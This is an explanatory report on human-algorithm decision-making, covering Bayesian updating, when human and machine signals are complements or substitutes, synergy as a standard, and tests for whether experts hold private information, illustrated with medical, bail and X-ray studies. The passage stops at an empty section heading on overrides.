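# How People With Limited Attention Combine Machine Predictions With Their Own Information

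## A person, an algorithm and information only the person can see

Algorithms that estimate something about an individual case, such as a patient's risk of complications or a borrower's chance of default, now inform decisions in medicine, lending, child welfare and many other fields. In high-stakes work, a person usually still makes the final choice and treats the algorithm's output as one source among several. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists who study this arrangement start from the fact that this person often knows, or could find out, things the algorithm has no access to, and that finding them out takes time and concentration. The usefulness of a prediction therefore depends partly on how good it is, and partly on what the person then looks into and how she combines the information.

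### One decision, two signs

Suppose a doctor must predict whether a drug will work for a patient. It works only if a blood marker and the patient's daily routine are both favourable. The routine matters because the patient has to take the drug at fixed hours for months, which some people's lives don't allow. An algorithm reads the marker from the patient's records, without error and with no effort from the doctor. It cannot report the routine, because the records contain nothing about it. The doctor can learn about the routine by talking to the patient, but getting past "I'm sure I'll manage" takes effort. She could also find the marker in the records herself, but that would take still more time.

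The prediction is the algorithm's output about the case, whether a label, a probability or a recommendation. The patient's routine is private information, which is evidence that the person can obtain and the algorithm cannot. The example has the same elements as the model in *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024), where a machine provides a decision-maker with accurate but sometimes incomplete information that requires no cognitive effort.

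In this example, 600 of every 1,000 such patients have a favourable marker and 600 have a workable routine. The two signs are unrelated, so 360 patients have both, and the drug works for those 360.

Real cases divide the evidence in much the same way. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "unobservables" for features that influence the outcome but are missing from the model's inputs. It gives the example of a hospital, where an algorithm may be better at parsing data from bedside monitors, while a physician is better at noticing a change in the patient's emotional state. On a child maltreatment hotline, the model receives the family's administrative records and the call worker hears the phone call. Call workers told interviewers they were unsure what information the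 model received. The doctor in the example knows exactly what information the algorithm receives, which many real users do not.

An algorithm can lack a piece of information for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the gap will last. Holstein and colleagues note that some human impressions are hard to put into a data field without losing the context that made them informative. Other gaps involve ordinary data. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studies radiologists who read chest X-rays, and defines "contextual information" as whatever the humans have and the AI does not. In the experiment, this consists of the treating doctor's indications, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Radiologists typically have all of these, but logistics and privacy law make them difficult to obtain for training an algorithm.

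Algorithms can now interview patients too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE, a Google system built on a large language model, take histories by text chat from 100 patients of a Boston clinic in the days before their appointments. A physician watched every chat, and the clinic's doctors received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The example assumes that only the doctor can talk to the patient, though the technology no longer imposes that limit. The analysis requires only that the algorithm lack some relevant information, and which information it lacks will change as the technology does.

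### Beliefs, signals and Bayes' rule

Before the doctor opens a file or asks a question, her best estimate of the chance that the drug will work is 36 percent, the share of similar patients for whom it works. This estimate is her prior belief. A signal is anything she can observe that is more likely, or less likely, when the drug would work than when it would not, and so gives her a reason to revise her estimate. The prediction and her impression from the conversation are both signals. The revised estimate is her updated belief, also called the posterior.

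The prediction is easy to understand. If the marker is unfavourable, her belief that the patient will respond drops to zero. If it is favourable, the patient belongs to the group of 600, of whom 360 will respond, so her belief rises to 60 percent.

The conversation is harder to digest, because people are vague or optimistic about their own habits. Suppose a short conversation leaves the doctor with the right impression of the patient's routine four times in five, whichever way the truth lies. How far should a good impression move her? Bayes' rule gives the answer: take the cases in which the signal appears and the drug works, and divide them by all the cases in which the signal appears. Among the 600 patients with a favourable marker, 360 have a workable routine, and she will form a good impression of 288 of them. The other 240 do not, and she will mistakenly form a good impression of 48.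 Good impressions thus come from 336 patients, and the drug works for 288 of those. In probabilities:

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{good impression}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

After a bad impression the same count gives 72 patients out of 264, or about 27 percent. The 0.6 in the formula is her belief after seeing the prediction, since each updated belief becomes the prior for the next signal. She can update in steps like this because her impression of the routine is not based on the marker.

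*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* reports that studies have repeatedly shown that most physicians cannot work out the probability of disease after a positive test. In the standard example, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 90 percent of women with cancer and 9 percent of women without it. A woman who tests positive then has only about a 9 percent chance of having cancer. Significantly more people find the right answer when the problem gives numbers of people instead of percentages. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* takes such a version, with slightly different figures, from the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. In it, 80 women with cancer and 950 without it test positive, so the chance of cancer after a positive test is 80 out of 1,030.

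### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

The doctor has to turn her belief of 86 or 27 percent into a yes or a no, and she can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a yes when the truth is no, and the patient takes a drug for months that does nothing. A false negative is a no when the truth is yes, and the patient misses a drug that would have worked. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, weights both errors equally. A doctor who cares only about accuracy says yes whenever her belief is above one half.

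False positives and false negatives are often not equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues' general rule is to say yes when the odds in favour exceed the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. The same logic applies to the umbrella example in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Leaving the umbrella at home on a wet day loses 100 points and carrying it on a dry day loses 50, so it is better to take it once the chance of rain exceeds one in three.

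For the doctor, suppose that missing a patient whom the drug would help is three times as bad as treating one in vain. The bar then falls from 50 to 25 percent. She would treat a patient with a favourable marker even after a bad impression, because 27 is more than 25, and the short conversation could not have changed her decision. The same talk with the same patient can be decisive or idle depending on what the errors cost. (The running example keeps the two costs equal unless the text changes them.)

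Measuring accuracy also requires a standard of truth, and most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare their radiologists and the algorithm with the combined assessments of five board-certified specialists, each with at least ten years of experience. "Accurate" in that study means close to expert opinion, so an algorithm that correctly detected something all five experts had missed would be scored as less accurate.

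### Three performances to compare

To judge the pairing, one has to know how well the person does alone, how well the algorithm does alone, and how well the person does with the prediction. In the example the algorithm alone says yes to every favourable marker. For the doctor alone, suppose that she has time for the short conversation but not for the records. With the prediction in hand she holds the same conversation and combines the two signals by Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 patients:

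| Who decides | Right | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 656 | 272 | 72 |
| Algorithm alone | 760 | 240 | 0 |
| Doctor with the prediction | 880 | 48 | 72 |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) named the two comparisons that matter here. Augmentation means that a person does better with the prediction than alone, and synergy means that she also does better than the algorithm alone. The doctor in the table achieves both, but only because she reasons flawlessly in the example. If the prediction had raised her from 656 to 720, she would have shown augmentation without synergy, and the hospital would have got more accurate decisions by letting the algorithm decide.

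The right comparison depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out automation, in which the algorithm decides without the person, the relevant test is augmentation, or whether the person does better with the algorithm than without it. Elsewhere, Vaccaro and colleagues observe, people who praise the combination mostly assume that it beats both the person and the algorithm alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. Experiments often cannot test this assumption because they don't measure how the algorithm performs by itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a figure for the AI alone.

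Researchers use different terms for synergy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call it "complementarity", and Guo and colleagues call it "complementary performance". This report uses "synergy" for the performance and "complements" for signals that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The terms are kept separate because a person can receive such signals and still perform badly.

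### What the prediction adds, what it does to effort, and how well the person uses it

The 880 in the table rests on assumptions that may fail. The most basic is that the prediction gives the doctor new information. If she had already read the records, hearing the marker again would add nothing, however accurate the algorithm. The algorithm's own score therefore does not measure how much the prediction adds to what the person knows. Amin and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction, focusing on how much the best possible decision improves when the AI's signal is added to the information the human already has.

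The table also assumes that the doctor talks to every patient as carefully with the prediction as without it, but she may well not. Nothing the 400 patients with an unfavourable marker say could change her answer, so she has no need to talk to them carefully. For the other 600, the outcome now depends entirely on the routine, which gives her a reason to talk longer than before. But a belief of 60 percent is already above the threshold for a yes, and a doctor with a full waiting room might just say yes. If she did that for all 600, she would get 760 patients right, exactly as many as the algorithm. How the prediction affects her effort is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on how demanding attention is for her.

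Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this order of events, in which a person receives advice, chooses how much effort to put into finding out more, and then acts. Their example is a clinician who sees a risk score and then decides whether to review more records or order tests. They judge the advice by the quality of the final action and leave out the effort, because the person often bears it privately and an outside analyst can hardly observe it. The person herself weighs both the effort and the quality of the action. A prediction that saves a doctor ten minutes per patient helps her even if her patients fare no better, but a single score that combined time saved with correct decisions would not show which of the two had changed.

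The result also depends on whether the person uses the prediction well. Suppose a patient has a favourable marker but gives the doctor a bad impression. The right belief is 27 percent and the right answer is no. A doctor who trusts the algorithm so much that she always says yes in such cases gains nothing from the conversation, and she too ends up with 760. One who ignores the algorithm and goes by her impression alone is back at 656. Reliance is how far the final decision follows the prediction. It is appropriate when the person follows the prediction where doing so improves the expected result. Agarwal and colleagues ask how people combine predictions with their own information, and what people's mistakes imply for who should decide which cases.

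You can't tell from the final score whether a doctor failed to gather information or failed to use it. A doctor who skips the conversation and one who has it but then overrides her own impression both get 760 patients right, with the same 240 false positives. A lighter workload might help the first doctor, but it wouldn't help the second, because she already had the information and gave it no weight.

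## When two sources of information are complements and when they are substitutes

Without the algorithm, talking to patients helps the doctor very little. She makes the correct decision for 656 of 1,000 patients, only 16 more than if she refused everyone the drug without talking to them. When she also has the algorithm's prediction, the same questions and answers raise the number of correct decisions from 760 to 880, a gain of 120.

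### The value of a signal

The value of a signal is how much it would improve the expected result of a decision if the person used it optimally. The comparison starts from the best she could do on her prior belief alone. If $u(d,y)$ is the payoff from decision $d$ when the truth is $y$, the value of a signal $S$ is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,y)\mid S]\Big]-\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d,y)]$$

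The first term is the average payoff when a person sees the signal, updates her belief and makes the best decision, with each thing the signal might show weighted by its probability. The signal's value can't be negative, since she can always ignore it. It is zero if nothing the signal could show would change her decision, no matter how far it moves her belief.

Write $A$ for the algorithm's prediction and $H$ for what the human finds out herself. With accuracy as the payoff, the prediction alone is worth 12 percentage points (from 64 to 76 percent) and the conversation alone 1.6. Their joint value, $v(A,H)$, is 24 points. The marginal value of the prediction is what it adds for someone who already has $H$:

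$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H)=24-1.6=22.4$$

Amin and colleagues would judge an assisting algorithm by this figure, which here is nearly twice the 12 points the prediction is worth alone. All these values are upper limits, and a person who misuses a prediction can end up worse off than without it.

### The test for complements

The effect is clearest when each sign is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have a favourable marker, 500 have a workable routine and 250 have both. A doctor who knows neither sign says no to everyone and is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose she learns only the marker. If it is unfavourable, her answer is still no. If it is favourable, the chance that the drug works rises from 25 to 50 percent, so she is right half the time whichever answer she gives. Her overall accuracy stays at 75 percent. Learning only the routine also leaves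 it at 75 percent. If she learns both signs, her accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, to 100 percent.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable when the other becomes available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. For any given decision, this comes down to comparing the joint value with the sum of the separate values:

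$$v(A\mid H)>v(A)\iff v(A,H)>v(A)+v(H)$$

The equally likely signs pass easily, with 25 points against zero. So do the marker and the short conversation, with 24 against 13.6. (The word has other uses in economics. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, applies it to sources that a person chooses between and never combines.)

Börgers and colleagues' definition requires the relation to hold in all decision problems. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, object that most pairs of signals can be either complements or substitutes, depending on the decision, so they define the terms relative to a particular decision. For example, rain is likely when the temperature and the dew point are close together, so someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs both readings, which makes them complements. For someone deciding how warmly to dress, the same readings are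 substitutes, because each makes the other less useful.

The example of the doctor's two signs supports them. The four combinations of signs are still equally likely, but a missed responder now counts three times as much as a patient treated in vain. With no information, treating everyone produces a loss of 750 units per 1,000 patients (750 treated in vain), and treating no one produces the same loss (250 missed, times three). If she knows the marker, she treats only the 500 patients for whom it is favourable. Half of them don't benefit, so the loss falls to 250. Knowing only the routine would also reduce the loss by 500 units, but knowing both signs reduces it by only 750, less than the 1,000 that the separate reductions add up to. The signs have become substitutes, though the patients and the drug are the same. When the doctor's default is to refuse, only two favourable signs can justify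 treatment. When she is inclined to treat, one unfavourable sign is enough for her to refuse, so the second is redundant for the 250 patients who have two.

Chen and Waggoner prove that independent signals are complements in every decision problem that meets a smoothness condition. A yes-or-no choice with a sharp threshold doesn't meet it, which is why the doctor's signs could switch between being complements and substitutes. If she instead had to state a probability, and was penalized by the square of her error, whichever sign she saw first would remove a third of her expected loss and the other would remove the rest.

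A signal can also contain some parts that complement what a person knows and others that substitute for it. A prediction might combine a laboratory pattern the doctor has never seen with a reading of a scan she has already studied. Chen and Waggoner show that a small change in the decision can turn such a mixed signal from a complement into a substitute, and that whoever controls the signal can also change which it is by withholding one part. So whether a prediction complements a person's knowledge depends partly on how much of the algorithm's output they see.

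### A rare disease, and a second look at the same X-ray

Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which the joint value is much larger than the separate ones. A disease affects 0.1 percent of patients. The doctor and the algorithm each flag 70 percent of patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. The doctor relies on what she observes at the bedside, while the algorithm uses laboratory results and past records. Because their evidence differs, a flag from one does not make a flag from the other more likely among patients with the disease, or among those without it.

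Of 100,000 patients, 100 are sick. A single source flags 70 of these and 999 healthy people, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5 percent chance of being sick. Both sources flag 49 of the sick but only about 10 of the healthy, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1 percent chance of being sick. If a doctor treats only patients who are more likely than not to be sick, she would never treat anyone based on one source, so each source alone has a value of zero. With both, she treats about 59 people, 49 of whom are sick, and misses the other 51 sick patients.

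This result depends largely on the disease being rare. If half of all patients have the disease, the same two sources, with the same error rates, become substitutes. A doctor with neither source diagnoses 500 of 1,000 patients correctly. One source raises that to 845, and the second adds only 100 more, because a single flag is now convincing and the second mostly confirms it.

Amin and colleagues contrast the rare disease case with an algorithm that mainly summarises an X-ray the expert has already read. The algorithm could help someone who can't read X-rays, but its marginal value to the expert is close to zero. They prove that the ratio of a prediction's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. An algorithm may therefore score higher on a benchmark by getting better at reading evidence the expert already reads well, yet be hardly any more useful to her.

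Two readers can, however, extract different information from the same picture. Guo and colleagues took radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays and five image models trained on such X-rays, and measured how well each could predict the results of two blood tests. Combining the reports with any of the models gave more information about the results than either gave alone. Some of what the models added may be things the radiologists saw but had no reason to mention, since they had not written their reports to predict blood tests. Even so, to tell whether a prediction is redundant, one has to check whether it improves on the best decision possible with the person's own assessment alone, not just whether both were based on the same inputs.

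Guo and colleagues also tested whether this measure identifies the more helpful algorithm. They had 421 people guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Everyone saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four undisguised features. The AIs were equally accurate, each off by a little over 14 percent on average, but by the researchers' measure the six-feature AI could add 4.6 percentage points of accuracy to people's guesses, while the four-feature AI could add 2.0.

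People's average error fell by 6.2 points with the six-feature AI and by 6.0 with the other, a very small difference in the predicted direction. The difference was larger when the screen also highlighted the features through which the AI was adding new information, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. Both AIs helped by more than their measured value. This is possible because the measure assumes that people already make the best use of the information in their own guesses, and an estimate from either AI could also correct guesses that fell short of that.

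### Three meanings of "substitution"

When people say that an algorithm substitutes for human judgement, they may mean that its information is redundant, that it replaces a person's effort, or that it makes the decision instead of that person. Börgers and colleagues' test concerns only the first meaning, and two sources can be substitutes in that sense even if the second still adds something to the first.

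People can put in less effort even when the information is complementary, as the busy doctor does when she says yes on a favourable marker alone. They can also put in less effort because the information is redundant, and this can be beneficial. If the doctor used to look up the marker herself, an algorithm that reads it for her gives her no information she wouldn't have had, but it frees time that she can spend talking to patients, although the values of the signals don't determine whether she will.

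The organisation chooses whether to replace the decision maker. A hospital could automate the decision even though the doctor's conversations would add 120 correct answers per 1,000 patients, because it can't spare her for that many conversations. It could also keep her in charge when she adds nothing, because the law requires a doctor's signature.

### When the pair can beat both of its members

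Augmentation requires the prediction to add something to what the person knows, and synergy also requires her own information to add something to the prediction. If she uses both sources optimally, she achieves synergy exactly when $v(A\mid H)$ and $v(H\mid A)$ are both positive.

Complements always meet this condition. No signal has a negative value, so if the joint value exceeds the sum of the separate values, it must exceed each of them. Substitutes can also meet it, because their joint value can be larger than either value alone while still being less than the sum. The following table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 for the cases above, assuming optimal use. In the last row, the algorithm only repeats the doctor's flag.

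| Case | No signal | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Both | Relation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely signs | 750 | 750 | 750 | 1,000 | Complements | Yes |
| Marker and short conversation | 640 | 656 | 760 | 880 | Complements | Yes |
| Common disease, separate evidence | 500 | 845 | 845 | 945 | Substitutes | Yes |
| Common disease, repeated flag | 500 | 845 | 845 | 845 | Substitutes | No |

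Pairing a person with an algorithm can therefore reduce errors even when their information sources are substitutes. In the third row, the two sources are clearly substitutes, but together they still correct 100 errors that either would make alone.

The same condition can be stated in terms of who corrects whom. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, split synergy into augmentation of the human and augmentation of the AI, and derive both from cases where one side corrects the other's errors. In the running example, the doctor overrules the algorithm's yes for 264 patients. She is right about 192 of them and wrong about 72, a net gain of 120 over the algorithm alone. The algorithm's no, in turn, stops her from treating 224 patients who made a good impression but had an unfavourable marker. Her whole gain over working alone comes from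 these patients. Campagner and colleagues warn of a "dominance trap", observed in clinical data, in which a much stronger algorithm discourages people from making the corrections that synergy depends on.

Counting corrections works well as long as the two sides start from different answers. But in the rare-disease case, the doctor alone and the algorithm alone would each treat nobody, so they never disagree, yet together they find 49 sick patients. To find them, the doctor needs to see the algorithm's flag or the 6.5 percent, because the verdict "don't treat" isn't enough.

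Some researchers want a stricter benchmark than the better of the two averages. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares the pair with whichever member does better on each separate case. In the running example, at least one of the doctor and the algorithm, each working alone, would have been right for 952 patients, so the doctor's 880 falls short. Ferrario proves that no procedure that selects one of the two answers can beat this benchmark, because even a perfect selector would only equal it. Averaging numerical estimates can beat it. If a person guesses 90, an algorithm guesses 110 and the truth is 100, the average is more accurate than either guess.

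Combining evidence can beat Ferrario's case-by-case benchmark even when the answer is only yes or no. With the two equally likely signs, a doctor who says yes only when her belief exceeds one half would refuse everyone if she knew just one of the signs, so the benchmark is 750, while using both signs together reaches 1,000. The benchmark is an informative ceiling for choosing between two finished answers, but it is too severe a test of whether to pair a doctor with an algorithm, because nobody knows in advance which of them will be right about the next patient.

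### The dispute over synergy as a standard

A different criticism is that synergy is a poor standard whatever threshold one uses. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises four objections to treating synergy, which it calls "complementarity", as the gold standard for human-AI work, then proposes a smaller role for it.

One objection to synergy is that it has a thin theoretical basis. Researchers define it by comparing scores, and they usually explain it by differences in information and ability between people and algorithms, which leaves open how the two should reconcile their answers. Ferrario and colleagues respond with computational reliabilism, a theory from epistemology. It holds that a person is justified in accepting a computational result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives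 adequate results for the task. They treat the doctor and the algorithm together as such a process, and past synergy as one piece of evidence that it is reliable. Campagner and colleagues agree that synergy can be evidence of reliability, but they also address the objection more directly by giving mathematical conditions for when synergy arises.

Another difficulty is that synergy, like any measure of accuracy, is known only afterwards. Measuring it requires the true answers and a record of what the person, the algorithm and the pair each concluded, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about her current patient. Ferrario and colleagues answer that a track record can still support trust in the process, provided the record stays stable when the algorithm is updated or the doctor learns. Unlike accuracy, synergy also depends on how well doctors would have done without the prediction,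 which nobody observes once they see it for every patient.

The strongest objection is that synergy is relative. A poor doctor and a poor algorithm can show synergy by doing less badly together than either does alone, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. A doctor who defers to an algorithm that is always right makes no mistakes, but the pair shows no synergy because it can't beat the algorithm alone. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. They want it considered alongside other evidence, such as validation on the right kind of cases, error rates for different groups, and monitoring after deployment.

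In one example, Jack, a mathematics student, works through exercises with a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, and he and the chatbot regularly catch each other's errors. This record of synergy gives a classmate who has forgotten his homework some reason to accept Jack's answers. The classmate would have a better reason if someone had tested the chatbot on mathematics.

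The remaining objection is that a yes-or-no criterion ignores both the size of the gain and what it costs. Ferrario and colleagues propose to subtract the cost. If $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better member alone, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $r$ is the smallest reduction an institution will accept per unit of cost, the pairing is worthwhile when

$$\Delta - r\,c > 0$$

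In the running example, the doctor makes 120 more correct decisions than the algorithm, and she needs to talk only to the 600 patients with a favourable marker, which is five conversations for each extra correct decision. Whether this is a good use of her time depends on how harmful the errors are and what else she could be doing, so two hospitals could reasonably disagree. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where it is usually not worthwhile for the examiner to work jointly with a voice-recognition tool. Their conclusions match on most recordings, joint work improves the result only slightly, and every extra round of checking takes scarce expert time and must be defensible in court.

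These arguments count more against requiring synergy than against the comparison used to test for it. An institution that is free to automate still has to ask whether the person improves on the algorithm, and it can't find that out from a list of good practices. The institution can report the size, stability and cost of the gain, as Ferrario and colleagues recommend to designers.

They advise regulators not to require synergy at all, since institutions would then optimise for the comparison and neglect the rest of the process. A requirement could even penalise an improvement. Suppose an upgrade gave the doctor's algorithm each patient's routine as well as the marker. The algorithm would get all 1,000 patients right, and so would a doctor who followed it. The pair passed the test earlier with 880 correct decisions, but it would now fail with 1,000 because it would do no better than the algorithm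 alone.

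## Whether the person really knows something the algorithm does not

The running example assumes that the doctor has private information. In practice, a person who overrules an algorithm usually believes that she has information the algorithm lacks, but she may be mistaken. What she noticed may already be in the algorithm's data, or it may be unrelated to the outcome.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known case in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table, which turns past frequencies into predictions, gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg lowers the estimate to almost zero. She is right to do so, because the table does not take broken legs into account.

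Meehl accepted that experts could notice such things. But in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains that Meehl insisted on checking how often their guesses came true, and that these checks have mostly gone against the experts. Recht cites a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, about equal to the experts in 48 percent, and clearly worse in less than 6 percent. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, where one might expect them to discover broken legs.

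Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition. If the future resembles the past and everyone judges predictions by their average success, the best method is to group people with the same recorded data and predict whatever works best on average in each group. This argument assumes that the expert and the rule have the same data, so it doesn't cover the broken leg, which only the expert knows about.

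In a 1957 essay, Meehl gave a separate reason to distrust exceptions. A broken leg is unusually good evidence because anyone can verify the fracture and nobody disputes how it affects mobility. Few of the impressions that lead experts to want to overrule a formula are as easy to verify or as clear in their effects. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

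Suppose the table predicts a cinema visit on 1,000 Fridays and is right on 900 of them. On 20 of the 100 Fridays when it is wrong, the professor has a broken leg, and the observer overrules the table each time. She also overrules it on 80 Fridays when he merely looks tired, but he goes to the cinema on 64 of those. She ends up right on 872 Fridays, fewer than the table, even though she has useful information that the table lacks. If she had overruled it only for broken legs, she would have been right on 920. His tiredness is also useful information, since it lowers the chance of a visit to 80 percent, but she should still predict a visit because it remains more likely than not.

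### A test for private information

People can add information to an algorithm's predictions even when their own predictions are poor, so *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) warns against comparing experts' accuracy with the algorithm's to find out whether they know anything extra. The doctor in the running example is less accurate alone than the algorithm, but what she learns from her conversations improves its answers.

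A better method is to compare cases for which the algorithm makes the same prediction. It makes the same prediction for all 600 patients with a favourable marker, but the drug works for 86 percent of those who make a good impression on the doctor and only 27 percent of the rest. Her judgement could not have separated the patients this way if it were based only on the marker.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a general test that doesn't need exact matches, which are rare when an algorithm uses many inputs. No two X-rays, for example, are identical. They first choose a class of algorithms that someone could realistically use for the task. They then sort the cases into "algorithmically indistinguishable" groups, within which no algorithm in the class can usefully predict the outcome. Finally, they check whether human judgements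 still correlate with outcomes inside each group.

If they do, a very simple procedure can put them to use. Within each group $k$, it fits a straight line that predicts the outcome $Y$ from the person's judgement $\hat{Y}$. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, for every algorithm $f$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-\text{line}_k(\hat{Y}))^2\big]+4\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(Y,\hat{Y})^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]+2\alpha$$

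Here $X$ stands for the algorithm's inputs, and $\alpha$ for any small predictive power the algorithms still have inside the group. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}_k$, measures how closely judgements and outcomes move together. Among the doctor's 600 patients it is 0.144 and $\alpha$ is zero, so by the theorem her impressions will reduce the average squared error by at least 0.083. The actual reduction is 0.084, from 0.240 to 0.156. Where her judgement is unrelated to the outcome, the line is flat and the procedure gives her judgement no weight.

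A person can pass this test in two ways. She may have information that is missing from the inputs, or she may read the same inputs in a way that no algorithm in the chosen class can match. Only the first is private information. A better algorithm could remove the second advantage without new data.

### X-rays and bleeding patients

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to X-rays of patients who might have atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. On average, the human readers were no more accurate than the algorithms. But human judgement did improve the predictions for a group of nearly 30 percent of the patients, and the method can identify such patients in advance. Judgement also improved the predictions considerably when several algorithms agreed. Agreement among algorithms is weak evidence that a person has nothing to contribute, since the algorithms may all lack the same information.

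In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues studied 3,617 people who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, converts nine characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin, into a risk score from 0 to 23. Around 42 percent of the patients had an adverse outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of going home.

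| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of adverse outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

We can learn little about what the doctors knew from their low accuracy of 55 percent, because they were plainly trying to avoid false negatives. The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

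To find that out, the researchers first grouped patients who had the same values on all nine inputs. The 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The doctors' decisions seemed to carry extra information overall, but the groups were too small to show which patients this applied to. So the researchers settled for a simple class of algorithms, decision trees with at most three questions in a row about a patient. This left seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within these groups.

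Using the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A more selective policy would have left the decision to doctors only in the group where their judgement added most, and automated the other 86 percent of cases. Among patients with no adverse outcome, the share admitted unnecessarily would have fallen from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. However, the policy would have caught 97.4 percent of adverse outcomes, below the 99 percent minimum in clinical guidelines, so Alur and colleagues caution against using it for real triage.

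It is also unclear how much of the doctors' extra information was private. For example, the nine inputs don't include the patient's age, so a doctor who considered age could have passed the test using a fact in every hospital record. Agarwal and colleagues could isolate the contribution of such context more directly because they decided which X-rays came with a clinical history.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

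All these tests require data on what happened to each patient. In the emergency study, the researchers could follow the patients doctors sent home by seeing who came back. In many settings, the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial.

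A judge's private information can mislead an algorithm that learns from her past decisions. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 50 who have family in the courtroom. Five of them, or 10 percent, miss their court date. She jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed theirs. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would estimate that 10 percent of people with this record fail to appear, when the true figure for all 100 is 25 percent. It might then recommend releasing everyone, because its data don't show who had family in the courtroom.

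*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around part of this problem using New York City's bail decisions. Judges there receive cases more or less at random, and some are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest. They compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. Because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released, the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

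The algorithm did considerably better than the judges. In the study's simulations, which needed further assumptions about the jailed defendants, using it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear.

The researchers also asked whether the judges gained anything from what they saw in court. They trained another algorithm to predict, from the recorded data alone, whom a judge would release. This algorithm had no information about the defendant's manner or the family in the courtroom, yet its choices were better than the judges' own. On balance, whatever influenced the judges beyond the written record made their decisions worse. They may still have seen something useful, because a judge may respond to a reassuring relative and also to an irrelevant scowl, and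 the second response can undo the benefit of the first, as the professor's tired looks did for the observer.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct the algorithm's own predictions for the missing outcomes. The corrected predictions were more accurate.

### Overrides in shops and in hiring

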